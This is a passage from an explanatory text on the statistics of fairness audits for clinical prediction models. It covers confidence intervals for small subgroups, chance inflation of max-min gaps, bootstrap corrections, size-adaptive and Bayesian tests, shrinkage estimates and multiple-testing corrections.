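Longer names can also be ambiguous. Kearns and colleagues use "equal opportunity" for equal FPRs, whereas most clinical audits use it for equal TPRs. For differential fairness, Islam and colleagues apply the limit to every output, but Morina and colleagues apply it only to flags. In the glaucoma example, applying it to every output would count missed surgeries as well as caught ones, which would raise ε from 0.55 to ln(0.55/0.22), or 0.92.

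A paper may misstate a formula even when it credits the inventors. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) presents the measure of Kearns and colleagues as an unweighted gap between each group and everyone else. For a group that makes up 1% of patients and has a selection rate of 0.10, against 0.30 for everyone else, that version gives 0.20, while the original, which weights the gap by group size, gives 0.002.

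## Why small groups give unstable and inflated gaps

An audit estimates each group's TPR from the patients in the test set, and another sample from the same clinic would give a different estimate. When a group has few sick patients, the estimate can be far from the true TPR. The max-min gap is also too large on average, even when the model works equally well for every group.

### The standard error of a group's TPR

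Suppose a model flags each sick patient in a group with probability p, independently of the others. If the test set contains n sick patients from the group, the number flagged has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n divides its variance by n². The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of the result:

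standard error of the TPR = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The formula also works for FPRs and selection rates, with n as the denominator of each rate.

In a group of 250 patients with a base rate of 18.7%, the rate in the glaucoma cohort, about 47 have the outcome. If the model flags 45% of them, the true positive rate has a standard error of 0.073 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.32 to 0.59. An auditor who mistakenly used 250 as the sample size would get 0.39 to 0.51, which is less than half as wide. The FPR is more precise because it is estimated from the 203 patients without the outcome. At an FPR of 0.32, the interval would be 0.26 to 0.39.

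Halving the standard error takes four times as many sick patients. For a true TPR of 0.65:

| Patients with the outcome | 95% margin | Group size at an 18.7% base rate | Group size at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.21 | 107 | 400 |
| 45 | ±0.14 | 241 | 900 |
| 100 | ±0.09 | 535 | 2,000 |
| 400 | ±0.05 | 2,139 | 8,000 |

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* reports this instability across five random splits of the data. Each test set had only 9 to 13 diabetic patients over 50, and the standard deviation of that group's TPR across the splits was 0.20. The formula gives at most 0.17 for nine patients, so retraining the model on each split may have added some variation, although a standard deviation from five values is itself imprecise. The method being tested, which was meant to narrow the gap between age groups, narrowed it in three splits, widened it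 in one and made no difference in the other, so an analysis of a single split could have produced any of those results.

### Three intervals for five patients

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that is supposed to capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The share it really captures is its coverage. The textbook version, called the Wald interval, uses the observed TPR, p̂, in the standard error and sets z to 1.96:

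Wald: p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The Wilson interval instead contains every possible true TPR that would make the observed result unsurprising, using the standard error which that TPR implies. If the model flags x of n sick patients:

Wilson: (x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. If a model flagged x of the patients who had the outcome, the lower limit is the TPR at which the model would flag x or more of them only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the TPR at which the model would flag x or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

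For a group with five sick patients, the three methods give:

| Flagged | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.17 to 1.03 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 1.00 |

Two of the Wald intervals include impossible rates above 1. The last one has zero width, which would mean that five patients are enough to establish that the model never misses anyone. But a model that misses half of all sick patients would still catch five out of five about 3% of the time.

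If the true TPR is 0.80, the Wald interval for five patients contains it only 67% of the time, mainly because the model identifies all five in a third of samples. The Wilson interval contains it 94% of the time, and the exact interval 99%.

Larger samples don't always improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 observations but 91.9% with 40. The problem is worse for rare events, which matters for models with very low FPRs. At a true rate of 0.005, coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 observations to 79.2% with 592. Brown and colleagues also show that meeting the usual textbook conditions, such as at least five expected events and five expected non-events, does not guarantee good coverage.

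For up to 40 observations, they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. Above 40, they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two flagged and two missed patients and using the Wald formula. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative", but it suits an auditor who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95%. The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen uses Wilson intervals for sensitivity and similar rates.

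A subgroup table in *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* shows why confidence intervals matter. The model predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. Its TPR was 1.00 for patients aged 40 and over and 0.00 for those under 16, so the equal opportunity difference by age was 1.00. But there were only four non-responders in the older group and two in the younger. The Wilson intervals are 0.51 to 1.00 and 0.00 to 0.66, so the true TPR could be 0.60 in both groups. The researchers sensibly drew no conclusion about fairness.

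### How large a gap chance produces

If a model's true TPR is 0.65 in each of four groups with 45 sick patients each, the true gap is zero. But the observed TPRs will differ by chance, and the max-min gap subtracts the lowest from the highest. Because the result can't be negative, errors in different audits never cancel out.

Tables from industrial quality control give the expected size of this gap. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* defines d₂ as the average range (highest minus lowest) of a set of observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The four TPRs are roughly normal with a standard error of 0.071, so:

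expected gap = d₂ × standard error

University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists d₂ as 2.059 for four groups and 2.847 for eight, so the expected gaps are 0.15 and 0.20. University of Washington's *Critical values for the Studentized range* gives the range that only 5% of samples exceed as 3.63 standard errors for four groups and 4.29 for eight. About one in twenty of these four-group audits would therefore show a gap above 0.26, even though the model has no disparity.

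Those calculations assume 45 sick patients in each group, however many groups there are. A real test set has a fixed number of patients, so each added attribute also makes the groups smaller. The last two columns below divide the same 180 sick patients into more and more groups.

| Groups | Expected gap, 45 sick patients in each | Exceeded in 5% of audits | Expected gap, 180 sick patients in total | Exceeded in 5% of audits |
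|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

For a model that is perfectly fair on this measure, crossing race with gender would raise the expected gap from 0.06 to 0.15, and adding two age bands would raise it to 0.29. With 45 distinct sick patients in each of four groups, a gap of 0.33, like the one published in the glaucoma study, would be unusual by chance, but a gap of 0.20 would not be.

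A single tiny group can also inflate the gap. If three groups have 100 sick patients each and a fourth has five, the expected gap is about 0.22, which is larger than for eight groups of 45. This is the main statistical argument for requiring a minimum number of patients with the outcome in each group.

Chance inflates small gaps much more than large ones. With two groups of 45 sick patients, a true gap of zero is measured as 0.08 on average, a true gap of 0.10 as about 0.12, and a true gap of 0.30 as 0.30. When the true gap is large, chance rarely changes which group has the higher measured rate.

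The inflation comes from choosing the groups after seeing their rates. If an auditor decides beforehand to subtract Black women's TPR from White men's and keeps the sign, the result is correct on average, but its margin of error is still about ±0.20 for two groups of 45.

### The proof and the simulations

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six measures used to summarize differences across many groups are statistically biased. Averaged over repeated samples, each one exaggerates the true differences. The six are the max-min difference, the max-min ratio, the largest deviation from the average, the mean absolute deviation, the variance and an index from research on economic inequality.

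Their printed proof is for the mean absolute deviation. Let Y be a group's observed rate, Ȳ the average of all the groups' observed rates, and μ and μ̄ the corresponding true values. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so for each group:

E|Y − Ȳ| ≥ |E(Y − Ȳ)| = |μ − μ̄|

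Suppose a group's true rate is exactly average, but the observed rate is 0.05 too high in half of all samples and 0.05 too low in the other half. The errors average zero, but their absolute values average 0.05. Averaging the inequality over all groups extends the result to the whole summary.

Lum and colleagues show by simulation that the max-min gap is biased, which can also be proved in a few steps. The highest observed rate is never below the observed rate of the group with the highest true rate, and that group's observed rate equals its true rate on average. The highest observed rate is therefore, on average, at least as high as the highest true rate. By the same reasoning, the lowest observed rate is on average no higher than the lowest true rate, so the expected gap is at least as large as the true gap.

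For the variance between groups, they derive the exact size of the bias:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example with four groups of 45 sick patients, the true variance is zero and the expected observed variance is 0.071², or 0.005.

In their first simulation, Lum and colleagues split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups. They spaced the groups' true rates evenly between a lower bound and 0.9, tried several lower bounds, and averaged 1,000 runs for each setting. Every summary of the differences between groups was too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. When all the true rates are 0.9, the expected gap calculated from the control-chart table is about 0.02 with 5 groups and 0.08 with 25.

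The bias can also distort comparisons between attributes. Lum and colleagues describe an audit with 15 age groups and 40 languages, in which the model would seem less fair by language even if the true variation were the same for both. They caution that the steady growth in their simulation depends on equal group sizes. The estimate for an attribute with a few groups of very unequal size can be more biased than the estimate for one with many groups of similar size.

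### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around a complicated statistic. An auditor randomly draws patients from the test set, with replacement, to form a new sample as large as the original, then recalculates the gap. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recalculated gaps as the ends of the interval. This "percentile bootstrap" works well for many statistics, but resampling adds noise to the noise already present in differences between groups.

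The observed rates already vary around the true rates because of chance. Each bootstrap sample then varies around the observed rates. For a group with n sick patients and a true TPR of μ, Lum and colleagues show that the total variance of the resampled rate is:

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This is almost twice the original sampling variance, μ(1 − μ)/n. In the example with four equal groups, the standard deviation rises from 0.071 to 0.100. The true gap is zero, but the expected observed gap is 0.15 and the expected gap in a bootstrap sample is 0.21. The resulting interval is therefore centered above the observed gap, which already overstates the true gap.

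Theory predicts this failure of the bootstrap. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), a paper on choosing the subgroup with the largest treatment effect, explains that the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for a maximum when several candidates tie, which means that more data does not fix the problem. In a fairness audit, all the groups tie when the model works equally well for every group, so the bootstrap is least reliable for the fairest models.

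*Sharp Inference on Selected Subgroups in Observational Studies* (2021) offers two corrected bootstrap methods for the largest treatment effect among subgroups. One is more powerful when there are few subgroups, and the other is more robust when there are many. Auditors would have to adapt them to error rates.

Very small groups cause a separate problem for bootstrap intervals. If the model flags all five sick patients in a group, every bootstrap sample from that group has a TPR of 1, so the interval has no width, like the Wald interval. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes bootstrap intervals as unreliable in extremely small groups and proposes tests that adapt to group size.

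The problem can arise with only two groups, as in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*. With one threshold for everyone, the equalized odds difference was 0.384, with a bootstrap interval of 0.210 to 0.670. TPRs were 0.615 for women and 0.929 for men, a gap of 0.314, so the 0.384 must be the FPR gap. The other published rates imply that, among patients without reinjury, the model wrongly flagged 13 of 21 men and 8 of 34 women. The researchers attribute the wide interval to having only 13 reinjured women. Those women affect the interval, though not the FPR gap, because the TPR gap is the larger of the two in many bootstrap samples.

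Separate thresholds for women and men lowered the equalized odds difference to 0.164, with an interval of 0.044 to 0.431. The lower limit being above zero does not show that some disparity remained. The difference is the larger of two absolute gaps, so it cannot be negative and is almost never exactly zero, and the interval would exclude zero even for a perfectly fair model. If the true TPR were 0.80 and the true FPR 0.35 for both sexes, groups of these sizes would produce a difference of about 0.15 by chance. The new thresholds may have removed the whole disparity, but 96 participants are too few to tell.

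### The double correction

Because Lum and colleagues know how much noise adds to the variance between groups, they can subtract it. Their single correction subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance and sets any negative result to zero. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became popular for combining the results of medical and other studies. It gives a good single estimate, but intervals also need a correction for the noise that the bootstrap adds. The double correction works like this:

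1. Resample the patients within each group, with replacement.
2. Calculate each group's resampled rate, Y*, and the variance of these rates across groups.
3. Subtract the average over groups of 2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n².
4. Repeat several hundred times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Lum and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. Each group had 50 people, or group sizes ranged from 10 to 90. The groups' true rates were either all 0.8 or evenly spread from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 runs.

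| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When every group had the same true rate, an auditor using the uncorrected interval would have wrongly found a disparity in all 1,000 runs.

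The team then reanalyzed the Adult data set, which contains 1994 US census records for 48,842 people and is a standard test for fairness methods. Their model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year with 87.3% accuracy on the 30% of records they held out. They compared five racial groups, eight age bands and the 40 combinations. In the test set, 86% of people were White and 0.9% were American Indian or Eskimo. The oldest age band, 85 to 95, contained about 15 people (0.1%), and only the high earners among them counted towards its TPR.

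The uncorrected intervals for the variance in TPR excluded zero for both race and age, which would normally count as strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. That doesn't prove the model was equally good for every group, because a group with only a few high earners could have a seriously low TPR that nobody could detect. Lum and colleagues warn that false alarms can also do harm, since developers who retrain a model to remove a disparity that doesn't exist may make it worse for everybody.

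The double correction applies to the variance, so an auditor cannot use it to correct a max-min gap. The variance is also harder to interpret, although its square root, the standard deviation between groups, is on the same scale as the rates. The variance does not show which group fares worst, so the audit still needs the table of group rates with their intervals.

The method is also less reliable in the smallest groups. It estimates the noise from the resampled rates, so a group in which the model flags everyone appears to have none. On average, it subtracts 4% too little for a group with 50 sick patients and 36% too little for one with five. The smallest simulated group had 10 people, so the good coverage in the table does not extend to groups with two or three.

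### Comparing gaps between audits

Max-min gaps from two audits are directly comparable only if the audits have similar numbers of groups and similar numbers of sick patients in each group. A hospital that checks eight groups will tend to report a larger gap than one that checks four, even if both use the same model on similar patients. A small hospital will also tend to report a larger gap than a big one.

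Small groups also distort comparisons between repeat audits. Suppose a hospital has four groups with 45 sick patients each and a model with no real disparity. If the next audit includes four times as many patients, the expected gap falls from 0.15 to 0.07. The hospital might credit a change in the model for a drop that came entirely from the larger sample.

Ranking attributes by their raw gaps is therefore risky, because attributes with many categories or very small categories tend to rise to the top by chance. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* describes an automated audit that ranks attributes this way. For a model that predicted deaths among patients in an HIV trial, the software made gender the top priority because the model missed 75.0% of deaths among women and 33.3% among men. A rate of 75.0% could mean three missed deaths out of four or 30 out of 40, and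 only the second would be good evidence of a problem.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a summary score that averages, across groups, only the part of each group's gap that exceeds its uncertainty. This reduces false alarms, but a small group's wide interval can hide a serious failure, so a low score may just mean that there were too few data.

For an ordinary audit, it is simpler to report the gap that chance alone would produce beside the observed one. The control-chart tables assume equal standard errors, but a short simulation can use the real group sizes:

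```
pooled_TPR = all sick patients flagged / all sick patients

repeat 10,000 times:
    for each group:
        n = number of sick patients in the group
        simulated_TPR = random_binomial(n, pooled_TPR) / n
    store highest simulated_TPR - lowest simulated_TPR

print the average and the 95th percentile of the stored gaps
```

An audit with four groups of 45 might report a gap of 0.20, alongside the mean (0.15) and 95th percentile (0.26) of the gaps expected from chance alone. The auditor should not subtract 0.15 and treat the remaining 0.05 as the true gap, because the inflation depends on the true rates, which are unknown.

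## Testing for differences and borrowing information across groups

An auditor can check whether the groups seem to differ overall by comparing the observed gap with the gap expected by chance. To find out which group differs, the auditor can test each one against everyone else. If a group is too small for that test, the auditor can estimate its rate using data from related groups.

### A test that adapts to group size

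*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* describes a test that compares a group's selection rate with that of all other patients. It uses four counts: flagged and unflagged patients inside the group, and flagged and unflagged patients outside it. If all four are at least 30, the auditor uses an ordinary large-sample test, called a Wald test. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ among n₁ and n₂ patients, the standard error of the gap is:

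√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

A gap more than 1.96 standard errors from zero counts as a disparity.

If any count is below 30, the auditor switches to a Bayesian estimate, which uses the counts to update a prior distribution (which rates are plausible before seeing the data). The default is a flat Dirichlet prior, under which every way of dividing patients among the four categories is equally plausible. Using this prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary patient to each count.

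Suppose a model flags 1 of 10 patients in a group and 400 of 1,000 other patients.

1. Adding one to each count gives 2 flagged and 10 unflagged patients in the group, and 401 and 601 outside it.
2. The estimated selection rates are 2/12 = 0.17 and 401/1,002 = 0.40, a gap of −0.23. The raw gap was −0.30.
3. The updated distribution for the group's rate is Beta(2, 10), which has 95% of its probability between 0.02 and 0.41. For everyone else it is Beta(401, 601), with 95% between 0.37 and 0.43.
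4. A computer draws thousands of pairs of rates from these distributions and subtracts one from the other. The middle 95% of the differences runs from −0.38 to 0.01.

The Bayesian interval includes zero, so the auditor cannot conclude that there is a disparity. The Wald interval, −0.49 to −0.11, excludes zero and would have indicated one. The result depends on a single patient, because the Bayesian interval would also have excluded zero if the model had flagged none of the ten.

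To test equal opportunity, the auditor discards the healthy patients and counts how many sick patients the model caught and missed, inside and outside the group. If all the patients in the example were sick, the same arithmetic would give a TPR gap. To test FPRs, the auditor keeps only the healthy patients. Most clinical audits will need the Bayesian version for TPRs, because at a TPR of 0.80 a group must have 150 sick patients before the model misses 30 of them.

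The exact cutoff matters little. Across 20 random splits of the Adult census data, the test found 1,097 violations with a cutoff of 30 and 1,098 with a cutoff of 10. With a cutoff of 1, which means using the Wald test almost everywhere, it found 1,159.

The choice of prior matters more in very small groups. One group in the Adult data had two members, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The Wald interval for the gap between the group's selection rate and everyone else's was −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for two people. The flat prior gave −0.19 to 0.49. This interval is centered above zero, even though the model selected neither member, because the imaginary patients raise the group's estimated rate to 1/4, and everyone else's rate was about 0.20. A prior based on the training data gave −0.24 to 0.01. In a group of 210, all the priors gave nearly the same answer.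 An auditor whose model rarely flags anyone should therefore try a second prior on the smallest groups.

### What the test cannot detect

Some groups are too small to fail the test however badly the model treats them. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this the "no-power zone". Its edge is easy to calculate. If a model flags nobody in a group of n patients, the flat prior implies that the group's true selection rate exceeds r with probability:

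(1 − r)^(n + 1)

The test shows a disadvantage only if this probability is below 0.025 when r is everyone else's selection rate. If the model flags 10% of everyone else, 0.9³⁵ is just above 0.025 and 0.9³⁶ is 0.0225, so a group with no one flagged needs at least 36 members. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* reports a minimum of 35 for a population in which 90% of predictions are negative. A model with that selection rate could flag nobody in a group of 34 and still pass.

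TPRs are usually much higher than 10%, so it takes fewer patients to show an extreme failure. The next table shows results of the Bayesian test for groups of different sizes when everyone else's TPR is 0.80. The last column gives the chance of detecting a group whose true TPR is 0.60.

| Sick patients in the group | Most the model can catch if the test is to show a disadvantage | Chance of detection |
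|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (0.40) | 32% |
| 10 | 5 (0.50) | 37% |
| 20 | 12 (0.60) | 58% |
| 45 | 30 (0.67) | 86% |

If the model's true TPR is 0.60 in this group and 0.80 elsewhere, it misses twice the share of sick patients in this group. With ten sick patients in the group, the test would fail to detect that difference 63% of the time. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" should therefore also report the smallest difference the test was likely to detect.

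### Scoring only the part of a gap that exceeds the noise

A yes-or-no test result doesn't show how serious a disparity is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, from November 2026, uses the intervals from the size-adaptive test to build a score called significant excess. Each group's score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the 95% interval for its gap, or zero if the interval contains zero.

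In this example everyone else's TPR is exactly 0.80, and the group's observed TPR is always 0.50.

| Sick patients flagged | Gap | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | −0.30 | −0.65 to 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | −0.30 | −0.57 to −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 50 of 100 | −0.30 | −0.40 to −0.20 | 0.20 |

Averaging these scores over all groups gives one number for the model, but that number can be small even when one group has a serious problem. With 40 groups, an excess of 0.20 in one group adds only 0.005 to the average. An audit that uses the average should also list each group's score.

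The same paper introduces SAFER, a regularizer, which is a term added to the training objective to discourage unwanted behavior. SAFER penalizes a model mainly for gaps that stand out from the noise. Its developers tested it on five data sets about income, reoffending, credit (two sets) and public health insurance, but none about a clinical outcome. They required each method to cut the average significant excess in TPR by at least half, then compared log loss, a measure of prediction error that punishes confident mistakes. SAFER had the lowest log loss on all five data sets. On the income data it scored 0.383, against 0.411 for the next best method, but on German credit data the difference was only 0.001.

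Almost none of the gaps in the German data could be distinguished from chance. When the developers removed SAFER's noise filter on these data, log loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model scores by giving everyone a 50% risk. This supports Lum and colleagues' warning that "repairing" a disparity that doesn't exist can ruin a model. The comparison with other methods is less convincing because the developers measured fairness with the same score they designed SAFER to reduce.

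They also acknowledge the main weakness of the approach, which is that a real gap in a small group can score zero. SAFER then does almost nothing to reduce that gap. In the table above, the model misses half of the sick patients in every row, but developers who relied on the score would see no problem in the group of four.

### Borrowing from groups that share an attribute

A test based only on a group's own patients leaves out useful information from overlapping groups. If a model does worse for Black patients, for women and for people over 80, it probably does worse for Black women over 80 too, even if the test set includes only four of them who were sick.

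A hierarchical model combines both kinds of evidence. It predicts each group's TPR from the results for its race, gender and age, and then adjusts the prediction with the group's own data. In a simple version:

estimate = (sick patients flagged + m × predicted TPR) / (sick patients + m)

The number m is the weight given to the prediction, measured in patients. The analyst estimates it from how closely other groups' observed rates match their predicted rates. Suppose the predicted TPR for Black women over 80 is 0.56, m is 20, and the model flags one of the four who were sick. The estimate is (1 + 11.2)/24 = 0.51, far from the raw rate of 0.25. If the model had flagged 25 of 100, the raw rate would be the same, but the estimate would be 36.2/120 = 0.30. Statisticians call this pull towards the prediction "shrinkage".

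Herlihy and colleagues use a related method, structured regression, which fits one equation to the raw rates of all the groups:

group rate = baseline + race effect + age effect + gender effect + clinical effects + effect specific to this group

The clinical effects depend on group averages, such as the average number of hospital stays in the previous year. A penalty called the lasso shrinks every effect towards zero and sets many to exactly zero. The equation reproduces the raw rates if there is no penalty, and gives every group the same rate if the penalty is very strong. Herlihy and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best predictions on held-out data.

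Their experiment could measure the estimation error in each small group, which a real audit cannot do. They trained a model to predict readmission within 30 days on a quarter of the records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals, and treated its performance on the other 73,988 admissions as the true values. They then drew 20 evaluation samples of 5,000 admissions each, estimated six performance measures in 32 groups defined by race, age and gender, and compared the estimates with the true values.

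For groups of at most 25 admissions, structured regression tended to have the smallest errors. Herlihy and colleagues call its improvement over raw rates "particularly dramatic", but they show the size of the errors only in charts. Two simpler shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did nearly as well, and empirical Bayes was slightly better for larger groups. Structured regression also gave confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, with about the right coverage. An earlier Bayesian method called model-based metrics gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

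Shrinkage reduces error because raw rates in small groups are noisy. In a group with five sick patients and a true TPR of 0.65, the raw TPR is typically off by about 0.21. If the overall TPR were 0.75, an auditor who reported that rate for the group instead would be off by only 0.10.

### How shrinkage can erase an interaction

Shrinkage works well when small groups resemble the others, but intersectional audits are meant to find groups that differ. In the earlier example, a model flags 60% of sick Black women and sick White men, and 80% of sick Black men and sick White women. A regression with only race and gender effects would estimate 70% for all four groups, because the whole disparity is an interaction, meaning that the effect of gender depends on race.

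Adding an effect for each group solves this only when there are enough patients. The empirical Bayes formula that Herlihy and colleagues tested is:

estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (raw rate − average)

Here τ² is the estimated variance of the true rates across groups, and σ² is the squared standard error of the group's raw rate. For this model, with n sick patients in each group, the fraction in brackets is 1 − 15/n, or zero if n is 15 or less.

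| Sick patients in each group | Raw TPRs | Share of each deviation kept | Estimated TPRs | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.615 and 0.785 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.675 and 0.725 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 |

The formula is working correctly, because with 20 sick patients in each of four groups, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.21, so the raw gap of 0.20 is weak evidence of a real difference. But when the data can't distinguish a real interaction from noise, the formula produces nearly equal rates. A reader who sees only these smoothed rates will not know that the model missed four in ten sick Black women. The audit should therefore print the raw counts beside any smoothed estimate.

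Auditors can also test for an interaction directly by checking whether a regression fits better with an interaction term than without one. Herlihy and colleagues tried this on simulated data. The test detected the interaction they had built in between age and race (p = 0.002) and found no significant interaction when the two effects were additive (p = 0.089). But it also found a significant interaction (p < 0.001) in data where the number of diagnoses alone affected the result, so a low p-value is only a reason to look further.

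Repeated measurements of the same person can also create false interactions. When the same team tested speech recognition software on 4,282 recordings from only 105 people, the data supported an interaction between race and gender. After the team averaged the results for each speaker, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, although the separate effects of race and gender remained. Hospital data have the same risk because one patient may have several admissions.

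Himmelreich and colleagues object more broadly to Bayesian estimates. They accept that such estimates may be more accurate than raw rates, but argue that the estimates do not allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as confidence intervals. The choice between the two methods can also affect who bears the burden of proof when a group is small.

### Correcting for many tests

If an auditor tests eight groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, a perfectly fair model has about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. With 40 groups the chance is 87%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which is only roughly true when each group is compared with a pool that includes all the others.

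A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real disparity. Two common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The Holm–Bonferroni method limits the chance of any false alarm. With eight groups, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

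The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. For eight groups, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank i with i/8 × 0.05. The auditor then finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below that threshold and flags the groups at ranks 1 through i.

| Rank | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Groups flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg |
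|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.006 | yes |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.013 | yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.019 | yes |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.025 | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.031 | no |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.017 | 0.038 | no |
| 7 | 0.480 | 0.025 | 0.044 | no |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.050 | 0.050 | no |

Benjamini–Hochberg flags four groups. It flags the third, even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its limit, because the fourth group's p-value is within its limit. Holm–Bonferroni flags only the first group, and an auditor who made no correction would flag five. If a flag leads to a review of patient records, Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice, since a false alarm takes some staff time and a missed group may continue to be harmed. Holm–Bonferroni suits a finding that could by itself lead a hospital to withdraw a model.

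The *meval* toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen uses permutation tests with Holm–Bonferroni correction. A permutation test shuffles patients' group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. In the chest X-ray study, these tests showed a significant difference between racial groups in how often the model labeled patients with disease as having no finding. AUCs did not differ significantly. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but applying a single threshold produced different error rates.

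The toolbox compares each group with patients who differ on every attribute, an unusual choice that can hide intersectional disparities. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over and leaves out young men and older women. For the model with TPRs of 0.60 and 0.80, it would compare Black women with White men and show no difference, because both groups have a TPR of 0.60. Comparing Black women with everyone else would give a gap of −0.13.

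### What Cherian and Candès guarantee

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between flagging a group that a model may serve badly and certifying that it serves a group adequately. They consider a false certificate the more serious mistake. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for flags and, for certificates, limit the probability of making even one false statement about any group.

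Cherian and Candès prove that their flagging method controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups don't overlap. The guarantee also holds for overlapping groups if each patient's result is a yes or no, such as caught or missed, so an auditor can test Black patients, women and Black women together. The proof assumes that the auditor knows the comparison rate in advance, but most auditors estimate it from the same patients. When Cherian and Candès broke this assumption in experiments with census data, the share of flags that were false still stayed well below the 10% target.

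They also tested COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. Earlier work had shown that its FPR was higher for Black than for White defendants. By testing combinations of race, sex and age, they found that the high FPR among Black defendants came mainly from the younger ones, and that the rate was also high in most other groups under 25.

The certification method bounds the disparity for every group, and in large samples all the bounds hold at once in 95% of audits. It sets the margins by resampling the whole data set many times and recording the largest error across the groups each time. Errors in tiny groups would dominate this maximum, so the method gives them less weight, which makes those groups' margins much wider. With the settings in Cherian and Candès's main examples, if two groups each make up more than 1% of the data and one is a quarter the size of the other,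 the smaller group's margin is twice as wide, as with ordinary confidence intervals. If both are below 1%, it is 16 times as wide. The 95% guarantee formally includes very small groups, but their bounds are too wide to be useful.

The guarantee is also weaker in small data sets. In simulations with 100 or 200 observations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so in only 81% to 87% of trials. With 1,600 observations, they did so in 88% to 91%. Only sick patients count as observations for TPRs, so the sample sizes in many hospital audits will be at the lower end of this range.

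### Testing against a tolerance

A very large audit can find statistically significant gaps that are too small to matter. Cherian and Candès therefore let the auditor test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, such as 0.05. Suppose the overall TPR is 0.80 and the model catches 12 of 20 sick patients in a group. The gap is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.11. A one-sided test against zero gives a p-value of 0.03. A test against a tolerance of 0.05 counts only the remaining 0.15 and gives a p-value of 0.09. The data suggest that the group's TPR is lower than the overall TPR, but do not establish that the gap exceeds 0.05.

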